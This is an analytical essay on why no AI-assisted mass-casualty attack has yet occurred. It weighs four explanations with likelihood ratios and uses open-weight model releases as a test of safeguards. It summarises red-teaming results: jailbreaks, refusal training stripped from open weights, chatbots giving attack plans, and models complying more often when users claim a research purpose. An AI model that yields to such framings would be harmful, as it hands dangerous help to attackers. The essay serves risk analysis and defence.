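# Why AI misuse catastrophes have not happened: observations that would tell the rival explanations apart

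## The missing catastrophe and four explanations for it

An AI misuse catastrophe is a deliberate attack that causes mass casualties or comparable damage and that AI help made possible or much worse. Since 2023, companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) have warned that their own products could lead to one. Most of the warnings concern biological weapons, but some cover chemical weapons or large cyberattacks. As of December 2026, no publicly known attack clearly fits the definition above.

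How long the world will go without an AI misuse catastrophe depends on why none has happened yet. If hardly anyone wants to kill on that scale, or if almost everyone who tries fails at the laboratory work, better models may change little. If today's models are not good enough, this period ends when better ones arrive. If developers' precautions are preventing a catastrophe, the period ends when somebody gets an equally good model without those precautions.

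### Models, safeguards and uplift

Most people use a language model through the company that built it, which runs the model on its own computers. A model available only in this way is a closed model, and its developer can read, filter or block what users send and what the model returns. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that make up the finished system. Anyone can run it on their own hardware and alter it, and the developer cannot control how they use it.

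Safeguards are measures by a model's developer or host that limit harmful use. The most basic is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding wordings (jailbreaks) that get around the training. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has therefore used a classifier since mid-2025, a separate filter that detects and blocks output related to biological weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that these classifiers account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. Developers also watch for suspicious accounts, close them, and sometimes alert the authorities. In November 2026, Pakistan's cybercrime agency arrested a 17-year-old in Lahore over an alleged plan to bomb his college, after the FBI and Anthropic passed on information about his conversations with Claude, according to Rediff's *Pakistan Arrests Teen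 For Alleged AI-Assisted Bomb Plot On School* (2026).

Checks on orders for synthetic DNA are physical controls rather than safeguards, because they work the same way whichever model the buyer used, if any.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the internet alone. To measure it, researchers give one group a model and another group only a web browser, set both the same task and compare the results. The task may be written, such as a plan for an experiment, or it may take place in a wet lab, where people handle living or chemical materials and need more than a good plan.

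### The warnings

People worried about small groups getting terrible weapons before chatbots existed. Amodei opens his discussion with a passage that the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote about 25 years earlier, on technologies that would put mass destruction within reach of individuals. Anthropic began to apply this concern to language models in 2023. Amodei's essay, published on 26 January 2026 according to Fortune (2026), is one of the fullest statements of it.

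Amodei argues that a massacre takes both motive and ability, and that the two seldom meet in one person. People with the ability may even be less likely to have the motive, since someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. He argues that a sufficiently good model would break that link because it could talk an untrained person through the whole process over weeks or months, much as technical support talks a customer through a computer repair. By mid-2025, he writes, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He thought models were nearing the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but not a biology degree, produce a bioweapon from start to finish. He considers cyberattacks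 a lesser concern because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have some hope of keeping up.

In 2025 OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, tightened their precautions because the three developers could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Último Segundo's *Quando doenças são transformadas em armas biológicas* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service MI5, warned that AI could raise the risk from existing biological weapons and make new ones easier to produce, including for non-state groups. On 18 November the US senator Maggie Hassan said it was a question of "when – not if" a bad actor would use AI to plan and carry out a major attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO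 Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

None of these statements gives a date by which an attack should have happened. Amodei says he would bet against an attack the instant one becomes widely possible. His claim is about millions of people over a few years. The absence of an attack in 2026 therefore does not refute him, and how much each further year without one should count against him can be calculated.

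### What had happened by December 2026

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, which appeared soon after Amodei's essay, said that no AI-enabled bioattack had happened. In early December, a researcher who had interviewed 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram reviewed terrorists' use of AI in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* and concluded that the cases "have not yet reached the catastrophic threshold". An attempt that failed in a private laboratory, or one that a government keeps secret, would not appear in such accounts.

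There has, however, been a good deal of violence with some AI help. The monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 public cases in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, and links more than 70 deaths to them, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 and a school stabbing in Finland that May among such cases. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before one of the worst cases, the explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* found at least eleven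 plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI.

These are AI-assisted conventional attacks. People stabbed classmates and set off homemade bombs long before chatbots existed, and nothing public suggests that these attackers needed a chatbot to do the same. The cases show that some violent people turn to AI, but not that AI lets anyone kill on a new scale.

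Boko Haram is the hardest case for this distinction. Former members described using AI since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and learn how to arm drones. Each gain is small and the weapons are ordinary, but the interviewer argues in Homeland Security News Wire that such gains can add up to new capabilities. A conventional attack with enough AI help would count as "much worse" under the definition, but nobody has said how much help is enough.

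Ordinary crime with AI, such as fraud or data theft, is too small in scale to meet the definition, but the line between cybercrime and catastrophe is harder to draw. Amodei acknowledges that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, some of them large and some for state espionage. Written testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes criminals who used a model to help find and exploit an unknown software flaw and planned to use it on a mass scale, but Google and the software's vendor fixed the flaw first. According to the Bulgarian news report *Федерални агенти на САЩ са получили помощ от водещите AI чатботове*, the FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers were using an AI-driven tool to automate several phases of intrusions around the world. It is difficult for outsiders to tell whether any such intrusion has done damage comparable to a mass-casualty attack, since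 victims often keep the details private, so the claim that no catastrophe has happened is firmer for biological attacks than for cyberattacks.

Misuse also excludes accidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) act without authorisation. An agent that breaks into a system without being told to may do great harm, but no person has used it as a weapon. Amodei treats the two dangers in separate chapters, "autonomy risks" and "misuse for destruction", and the reasons for expecting or doubting one do not apply to the other.

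### Four explanations

The **low-demand explanation** holds that very few people both want to cause mass casualties and act on it. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the first question about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Most people do not want to do it, he said: "They're busy." Steph Batalis of Georgetown University similarly said that having the skill does not mean wanting to use it. US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history.

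That comparison covers people who have the skill but not the wish, whereas Amodei worries about how many people have the wish but not the skill, since AI would help them most. Still, he calls the gap between what models could do and what bad actors are inclined to do with them the best objection to his case. He grants that germs may infect the person who spreads them, are hard to aim, and do not suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and that a project lasting months needs more patience than most disturbed individuals have. He replies that motives can change, that ideological terrorists such as the 11 September hijackers have shown plenty of patience, and that the wish "only has to materialize once". Some former Boko Haram members also told the researcher Antonia Juelich that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, although The Decoder quotes her as saying that its use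 of AI "remains conventional".

According to the **safeguard explanation**, people do try to misuse AI, but refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans keep them from getting help. Its main premise comes from Amodei, who writes that models without safeguards would be close to dangerous. He does not claim that safeguards have already prevented an attack, so that part is an inference. Some evidence supports it. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had caught users asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins, and Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, counts five cases in which the users had hidden their countries. But Anthropic pointed out that such research can serve medicine as well as weapons, so these users may not have been would-be attackers.

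People easily get past safeguards elsewhere, which counts against this explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office reports that its investigators obtained largely viable plans for conventional attacks from four leading chatbots. It is uncertain how much this tells us about biology, because the classifiers Amodei describes are specific to biological weapons, so a request about explosives would not test them.

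On the **not-yet explanation**, models have not reached, or have only just reached, the capability at which attacks become feasible. Amodei accepts this explanation too, and by his account models were still approaching that threshold in January 2026. Tests of Anthropic's Mythos model fit this explanation. Hindustan Times reports that biologists with doctorates worked much faster and wrote better protocols with Anthropic's models than those who had only the internet, but every protocol contained errors that would have made the real experiment fail. In October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* by Stephen Casper and three co-authors. It similarly treats the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as still to come, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about it.

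The **bottleneck explanation** is that attacks fail at steps that AI advice does not make easier, such as hands-on skill, materials and organisation, however capable the model. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Hindustan Times that making a virus is harder than putting a DNA or RNA molecule into cells and hoping. Knowing why a delicate experiment failed, and what to do differently in the next, is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and struggle to write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of cold war bioweapons programmes, adds that users who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. Holders of this view most naturally cite a laboratory trial run in 2025, in which novices with chatbots did no better than novices with the internet.

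Attacks can fail because of poor organisation as well as poor technique. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people. Manheim argues that the attack killed far fewer people than it might have because the cult had not worked out how and where to release the sarin. But planning and logistics are the sort of work that language models already do fairly well, so the example also suggests that models could help attackers.

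### How the four fit together

Amodei can consistently hold two of these explanations because they concern different steps between wanting to kill people and killing them. The low-demand explanation is that few people want mass casualties and set out to cause them. Safeguards would stop those who turn to AI from getting its help. Insufficient capability would leave that help too inaccurate or incomplete to work from. Bottlenecks would stop people from doing the physical work and releasing the result.

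Written as a product, the expected number of attacks in a year is

N × h × c × p

where N is the number of people who try, h the share who get past safeguards, c the share of those whose advice is good enough, and p the share of those who complete the physical work. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 200 people try, safeguards stop nine in ten, the advice suffices for one in five of the remainder, and one in ten of these finish the job. The result is 0.4 attacks a year, so a year without one would be no surprise. Take the safeguards away and it rises to 4. Solve the laboratory problem instead, and it also rises to 4. With a perfect model it would be 2. In such a world it makes no sense to ask which explanation is the true one. One can only ask how small each factor is, and how quickly it is growing.

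The factors are also hard to separate cleanly. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the think-tank RAND reviewed the transcripts of the 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, which suggests that missing tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding the novices back. What looks like a lack of tacit knowledge in one year may turn out to have been a weak model. Safeguards can also be mistaken for low demand, because someone who expects a refusal or a visit from the police may never type the question, and a developer who counts suspicious requests will miss that person.

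## How an observation can tell the explanations apart

Seen from outside, an attacker with bad advice looks much like an attacker with good advice and clumsy hands. Both had a model's help, and both failed. For testing the explanations it is easier to merge the last two factors of the earlier formula, c and p, into one number, the chance of success with AI help. The decision to ask needs a number too. The expected number of attacks in a year is then

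N × s × g × q

where N is still the number of people who try, s the share of them who seek help from AI, g the share of those who get it, and q their chance of success once they have it.

N is close to zero if the low-demand explanation is right, and g is close to zero if the safeguard explanation is right. Under both the bottleneck and not-yet explanations, q is low. The difference is that q rises as models improve, perhaps steeply, if the not-yet explanation is right, and hardly changes if the bottleneck explanation is right. Telling these two apart therefore requires measuring q with one model and again with a more capable one.

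None of the four explanations is really about s. Safeguards can lower it all the same, by putting people off asking.

Some people who succeed with AI help would have succeeded without it. The number of attacks that AI adds therefore depends on q minus the same people's chance of success without AI. That chance is tiny for biological weapons, but it may be most of q for cyberattacks by skilled criminals.

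Other researchers have built similar models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that every step of the attack succeeds, and the damage. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, starts from the people who could carry out an attack rather than those who want to. By his count, about 89,000 people worldwide have the money, skill and operational competence to engineer a known virus. He then estimates how few of them would try in a given year, how likely the virus would be to start an epidemic, and how many people it would kill. He puts the chance that a lone attacker (his term covers groups of up to five) causes an epidemic at 0.15% a year. It rises to 1.0% if AI enables another 10 in every 100 science and engineering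 graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan the operation. These figures assume that nobody adds further precautions, which means setting s and g to 1 in the formula above, so they don't help in judging whether safeguards work.

Multiplying averages can mislead because the factors affect one another. Righetti points out that someone who expects a year's work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months' work and a 20% chance. A rise in q would therefore also raise N, and demand may look low today partly because the work is difficult.

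The factors also differ between kinds of attacker. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors gain information from AI but still struggle with the physical work, organised groups can pool their skills to act on the same information, and insiders can bypass the checks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 100 lone actors has a one in a thousand chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, and each of two groups has a one in ten chance. The groups would then account for two-thirds of the 0.3 attacks expected a year on average, so a trial with novices would miss most of the danger.

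### Likelihood ratios

An observation helps to choose between two explanations if it is more probable under one than the other. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the observation does not favor either explanation.

James Hawthorne stresses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* that what matters is only the ratio of an observation's probabilities under the two explanations, not how large those probabilities are. An observation with a one-in-a-million chance under one explanation and a one-in-ten-million chance under another is 10 to 1 evidence for the first, just as it would be if the chances were 50% and 5%.

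Suppose that in a laboratory trial, novices with a chatbot do no better than novices with a browser. Again with invented numbers, this result might be 95% probable if the bottleneck explanation is right and 90% probable if the not-yet explanation is right, because the model was an early one. The ratio is about 1.06, so the trial barely distinguishes the two, although it supports both over the view that chatbots already make novices competent. Now suppose researchers repeat the trial with a much better model, and another null result is still 95% probable under the bottleneck explanation but only 30% probable under the not-yet explanation. If the novices still gain nothing, the result favours the bottleneck explanation by about 3 to 1.

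One can multiply the likelihood ratios from separate observations if the observations are independent under each explanation. Two trials that share a design flaw are not independent.

A likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should shift the odds between two explanations, but the final odds also depend on the starting odds. Someone who thought the not-yet explanation ten times as likely as the bottleneck explanation should still favour it by a little over 3 to 1 after seeing evidence that favours the bottleneck explanation 3 to 1.

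This requires each explanation to be definite enough for us to calculate how probable the observation would be if it were true. Hawthorne uses the example of a coin. If the claim is that it lands heads exactly 65% of the time, we can calculate the probability of any run of tosses. To do the same for the claim that it lands heads more than 65% of the time, we must first decide how much weight to give 66%, 80% and every other possible value, which some statisticians think is too subjective to allow.

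The claim that very few people want to cause mass casualties is vague. It could mean three people a year or three hundred, and investigators should find very different things in each case. Murray and colleagues prefer numbers for a similar reason. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures show no change, researchers can easily go back and review the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to falsify.

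### The arithmetic of silence

Everyone starts from the observation that no catastrophe has happened, and one can calculate how surprising that is for any given rate of attacks. If attacks happen independently at a steady average of r a year, the probability of none in T years is e^(−rT). At an average of one a year, the probability of a year with no attacks is 37%, and the probability of four such years in a row is less than 2%.

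OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so by December 2026 the world had gone four years without a known misuse catastrophe. If such catastrophes happened at an average rate of about 0.75 a year, four years without one would have only a 5% probability. This rate comes from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If something has not happened in n trials, 3/n is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its rate. For example, if 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction, the reaction probably affects fewer than 1 patient in 500. Here n is four years, so the upper end is 3/4, or 0.75 a year.

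So the absence of attacks is good evidence against a rate of at least one attack every sixteen months. The people who issued the warnings gave no rate, but they don't seem to have expected attacks that often.

Years without an attack can also help to choose between lower rates. If attacks happen once every twenty years on average, the probability of four years without one is 82%. If they happen once every two years, as some might expect once the means are widely available, it is 14%. Four years without an attack therefore favour the lower rate by about 6 to 1, and each further year without one multiplies those odds by about 1.6.

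Quiet years are much weaker evidence about smaller risks. An added risk of 0.1% a year leaves a 99.6% probability of four quiet years, so four such years are almost no evidence about whether that risk exists. They also barely distinguish between Righetti's estimates of 0.15% and 1.0%, favouring the lower one by a ratio of only 1.03. It would take about 210 quiet years to reach 6 to 1, but a single epidemic traced to a lone attacker would favour the higher estimate by nearly 7 to 1.

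Righetti is very unsure of his estimate with AI help, and his 90% interval reaches 13% a year. Even at 13%, the probability of four quiet years would be about 57%.

The record is also too short to test other experts' estimates. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain capabilities. Four years without such an epidemic would be only 1.05 times as likely at a yearly risk of 0.3% as at 1.5%. The lack of recent biological attacks does set an upper bound on the risk, as Murray and colleagues say, but that bound is far above any of these figures.

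We can't test for a very small risk by noting that no catastrophe has happened yet, but such a risk can still account for many expected deaths. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, considered open-weight models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. He guessed that releasing them would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody released them and the closed models had good safeguards. Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which by his figure killed around 30 million people. He thought the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

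A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths gives 30,000 expected deaths, so the rest of the 100,000 must come from the "somewhat more" and from the possibility of something deadlier. Greenblatt says that pandemic deaths have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, enormous events make up much of the average. He calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on the number of at least slightly competent bioterrorists. When a commenter objected that real-world terrorists do not seem to maximise damage, he agreed that the scarcity of bioterrorists reduces the risk substantially, but his small yearly chance already accounts for this.

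How strongly a quiet year counts against the estimate depends on how those expected deaths are distributed. If they came from ten attacks a year with 10,000 victims each, a year without an attack would have a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so one such year would be enough to reject the estimate. But they come mostly from a yearly chance, a few tenths of a percent at most, of a much deadlier catastrophe, so a whole lifetime of quiet years would be more likely than not even if Greenblatt is right. He did not conclude that people worried about AI takeover should campaign against open-weight releases, because he expected open weights to help safety researchers reduce that larger danger, but he would not campaign for the releases either.

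The arithmetic also assumes that somebody would notice an attack. That is reasonable for a successful mass-casualty attack but much less so for a failed one, and N includes the people who fail. Righetti counts about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told him that the true number of people with the intention was above ten a year, more than thirty times as many. If only one attempt in thirty enters the public record, four years without a recorded attempt would be compatible with up to about 22 attempts a year.

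The rate is also unlikely to be steady, so a period with few attacks is weak evidence about how many will follow. Jihadist attacks in the West went from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, according to figures Righetti cites, and he worries that media coverage or one spectacular case could set off copycats.

### When to start counting

Four years is the upper limit, since the count should start only when models became able to give attackers useful help. If no model could do that in 2023, the year was equally likely to pass without a catastrophe under every explanation. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so it doesn't help tell the explanations apart.

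The starting date could be May 2025. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month and, as a precaution, treated it as having crossed the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns help for people with basic technical training. The period from then to December 2026 is about 1.6 years. With no attacks in that time, the upper bound from the rule of three is 1.9 attacks a year instead of 0.75, and the evidence favours a rate of 0.05 attacks a year over 0.5 by only 2 to 1. Attacks also take time to prepare. If the quickest takes a year, only 0.6 years count, which raises the upper bound to 5 attacks a year and lowers the ratio to 1.3 to 1.

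The capability may have arrived later than May 2025, because Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had it but did not show that it did. It may also have arrived earlier. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3, used by someone skilled at drawing out its abilities, was already over the threshold, and he believed that OpenAI had deployed it without comparable safeguards.

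The safeguard explanation has to be tested on different years. Anthropic's classifier for biological weapons dates from mid-2025, so if it works, g was low almost as soon as q may have become dangerous. The explanation therefore predicts no catastrophe while the classifier is in place. Years without a catastrophe could count against it only if people were able to use an equally good model without safeguards during those years.

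Anyone who picks a starting date should do it before counting. Otherwise they can easily move the date forward after every quiet year, and then no number of quiet years would count against the not-yet explanation.

### What each explanation predicts

Counting years without an attack, however accurately, cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same attack rate. Suppose 100 people a year seek AI help with a mass-casualty attack. In one world, safeguards stop all but 1 in 200 of them, and everyone who gets through succeeds. In another, there are no safeguards, and 1 in 200 succeeds. Both worlds average 0.5 attacks a year, so a year without an attack is equally probable in both, and the likelihood ratio is still exactly 1 after a century of such years. To tell these worlds apart, somebody has to observe one factor separately, either the share of people safeguards stop or the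 share of the rest who succeed.

Forecasters do change their estimates when they see such an observation, though not by much. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to estimate the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They surveyed the group again after the 2025 laboratory trial found no benefit from chatbots. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it, they gave higher estimates, and the median rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

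A fivefold gain in the laboratory only about doubled the forecast risk. That is reasonable, because the risk also depends on laboratory accidents, people who need no AI, and everything that can go wrong for an attacker after the laboratory work.

The table lists observations that could bear on one or more factors, and what one would expect to find if each explanation were the main reason no catastrophe has happened. A dagger beside an observation means that at least two explanations lead to the same prediction, and daggers in the cells mark the matching predictions.

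| Observation | Low demand | Safeguards | Not yet | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks after open-weight models catch up with guarded ones † | No rise † | A rise | No rise while even the guarded models fall short † | No rise † |
| Uplift on written tasks, from one model generation to the next † | Any result † | Already large when researchers switch safeguards off | Small at first, then growing | Any result † |
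| Novices' success in a wet lab, with and without AI † | Any result | A clear gain from models without safeguards | No gain from older models †, a gain from better ones | No gain from older models †, nor from better ones |
| Attempts that come to light † | Very few, in court records and developers' logs alike | Many requests that developers block or report | Attempts that fail †, because the advice was wrong | Attempts that fail †, for want of skill, materials or organisation |
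| Talk on criminal forums | Much interest in money, little in mass killing | Complaints about refusals, and demand for unrestricted models | Complaints that the answers are no good | Good answers, and trouble with everything after them |
| AI use in fraud † | Growth, since many people want money † | Little growth, unless safeguards against fraud are weaker | Growth, since fraud needs less capability † | Growth, since fraud needs no laboratory † |
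| Cyberattacks as models improve † | Destructive attacks stay rare | Growth mainly among attackers who get round safeguards | Growth with capability † | Growth with capability, since there is no laboratory step † |

The table's cells are rough, and someone who holds one of these views could reasonably dispute the wording. But the pattern of agreement among the explanations shows what each kind of evidence can test. Open-weight models mostly test the safeguard explanation. If attacks do not rise after people get a model as good as the guarded ones, that explanation becomes less plausible and the other three are unaffected. Evidence from fraud has the same limitation. Growth in fraud counts against the safeguard explanation only if developers guard against fraud as carefully as against weapons, which is doubtful.

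Uplift trials cannot provide evidence against the low-demand explanation, because if nobody wants to build a weapon, it makes no difference how well a chatbot could teach someone to do it. Trials do bear on the dispute over q. For that dispute, the change in results from one generation of models to the next is more informative than any single result, because the not-yet and bottleneck explanations predict the same results for early models.

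Observations that are weak evidence alone can be stronger together. If attacks do not rise after open-weight models catch up, that fits the low-demand and bottleneck explanations equally well. If investigators then keep finding people who had good advice but gave up in the laboratory, that supports the bottleneck explanation over low demand. If they search hard and find hardly anyone, that supports low demand over the bottleneck. A thorough search matters because most attempts may never reach a public record.

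The two rows on uplift should also be kept separate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift figures from studies as different as written tests, computer analyses and controlled laboratory work. It recommends measuring separately how AI affects finding information, planning an experiment, troubleshooting, doing the physical work and recovering from failure. A doubling on a written test and a doubling in a laboratory are both a twofold uplift, but only the laboratory result is direct evidence about the physical work.

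## Open-weight models as a test of safeguards

Every few months, a company publishes the weights of a model about as good as the best closed models were some months earlier. Anyone can then remove its safeguards, which creates a natural experiment. If safeguards are what prevents a catastrophe, attacks should become more likely once open-weight models reach the level at which developers of closed models thought strong safeguards were necessary.

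### The treatment and the comparison

The treatment in this experiment is access to a capable model without working safeguards. It makes a difference only to people who want to cause mass casualties, would ask an AI for help, would fail to get it from a closed model, and can run or reach an open-weight one. It changes nothing for those who already know how to get round a closed model's refusals.

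As an experiment, releasing open weights has no untreated group, because the weights become available everywhere at once. Researchers can only compare misuse before and after a release, and other things change over that time. For example, closed models also improve, and more people use AI for all kinds of tasks.

Comparing biological attacks with bombings would help a little. Anthropic's classifiers don't cover explosives, so an open-weight model with its safeguards removed should make more difference to someone planning a biological attack than to someone planning a bombing. If attempts at both rise together, wider use of AI is a more likely cause than missing safeguards.

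### How well open-weight models are guarded

Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up classifiers, monitoring and account bans. The published model keeps its training to refuse, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that one popular hosting site lists more than 8,000 models labeled with the usual term for versions without refusals.

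Some open-weight models have weak safeguards even before anyone alters them. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks (work that could serve medicine or weapons), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that it could not finish the cyber benchmark.

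The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a more mixed result with the same model. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 clearly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used published jailbreaks. It refused none of ten tasks that involved writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) with no openly malicious framing. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct.

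The two evaluations are compatible if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to stated intent. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) found the same weakness across the industry. It put nearly 2,500 prompts to 27 models, each a single question with no follow-up or jailbreak. Models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be doing research. About a third of all responses gave an attacker more than an ordinary web search would.

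The sample included two open-weight models already stripped of their safety training. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with all of them. For users of such models, g in the earlier formula (the share of people seeking help who get it) is therefore close to 1.

The benchmark also shows that the natural experiment offers little contrast between open and closed models for conventional attacks. *Guardrails Under Test*, a longer account of the same work, reports that 23 of the models were open-weight and four were closed, and that this difference did not explain which were safest. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, did best. If closed models often help with conventional attacks anyway, as the Government Accountability Office also found, then publishing an equally capable model changes little for someone planning one. The benchmark covered only 26 of about 150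 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, and four closed models are not many to generalise from.

None of these tests measured whether a person could act on the answers, so they provide evidence about g but almost none about q, the chance of success with AI help.

### When the treatment began

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its stronger biological safeguards switched on. OpenAI did the same on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on the web. Both companies did this as a precaution, so these dates do not show when the models became dangerous.

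Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best models, using an index that combines results on many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is generous to open-weight models, because one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled comparisons. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have a higher score, the lag rose to six months. It had earlier found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

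Three to six months after May 2025 is August to November 2025. For individual models, the table uses Epoch AI's scores and counts the months to the start of December 2026. It includes OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, because OpenAI used o3 as a comparison when it published an open-weight model.

| Closed model | Score | Developer's view of its biological risk | Open-weight model with a higher score | Months since |
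|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 143.4 | Could not rule out crossing the threshold | Qwen3-235B (Alibaba), July 2025, 145.8 | 16 |
| o3, April 2025 | 147.3 | Below the threshold | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot), January 2026, 148.2 | 10 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | Treated as over the threshold | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot), April 2026, 151.6 | 7 |

So the treatment may have begun as early as July 2025 or as late as April 2026. The scores could be off by several points either way, which makes the dates even less certain.

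In the first two rows, o3 scores higher than Opus 4, even though OpenAI thought o3 was below its threshold and Anthropic was not sure that Opus 4 was below its own. Either the companies set their thresholds at different levels, or a general index is a poor guide to how much a model can help a bioweapons project, or both. Greenblatt's 35% chance that o3 was already over the threshold is consistent with either explanation.

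Several sources suggest the later dates are more accurate. Epoch AI says its figure may understate the gap because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't release some of their best models. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares public with private tests and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to have roughly the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

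Researchers have measured the lag more carefully for hacking than for anything else. AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated attacks on computer networks, including one with 32 steps that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, trailed by five months on the short tasks and did worse on the long attack. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. The latest figure, from October 2026, is six to seven months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

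These figures cover only cyber capability, and AISI warns against using them to draw conclusions about anything else. If open-weight models lagged as far behind in biology as they did in cyber in 2025, they would have matched Opus 4's biology capability between November 2025 and March 2026.

There is very little public evidence on biology itself. For *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models one harmless question about preparing clinical samples for sequencing. Quick, a molecular biologist, graded the reports. Four open-weight models scored between 60% and 85%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. The newer Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The test had only one question and one grader, and it measured reading and synthesis rather than help with laboratory work. Still, on that question the lag between open-weight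 and closed models was close to zero.

### gpt-oss and what came after it

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, OpenAI ran the most direct test of what an attacker could get out of such a model. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers, acting as a capable adversary would, trained gpt-oss further on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges. They then compared its performance with that of other models.

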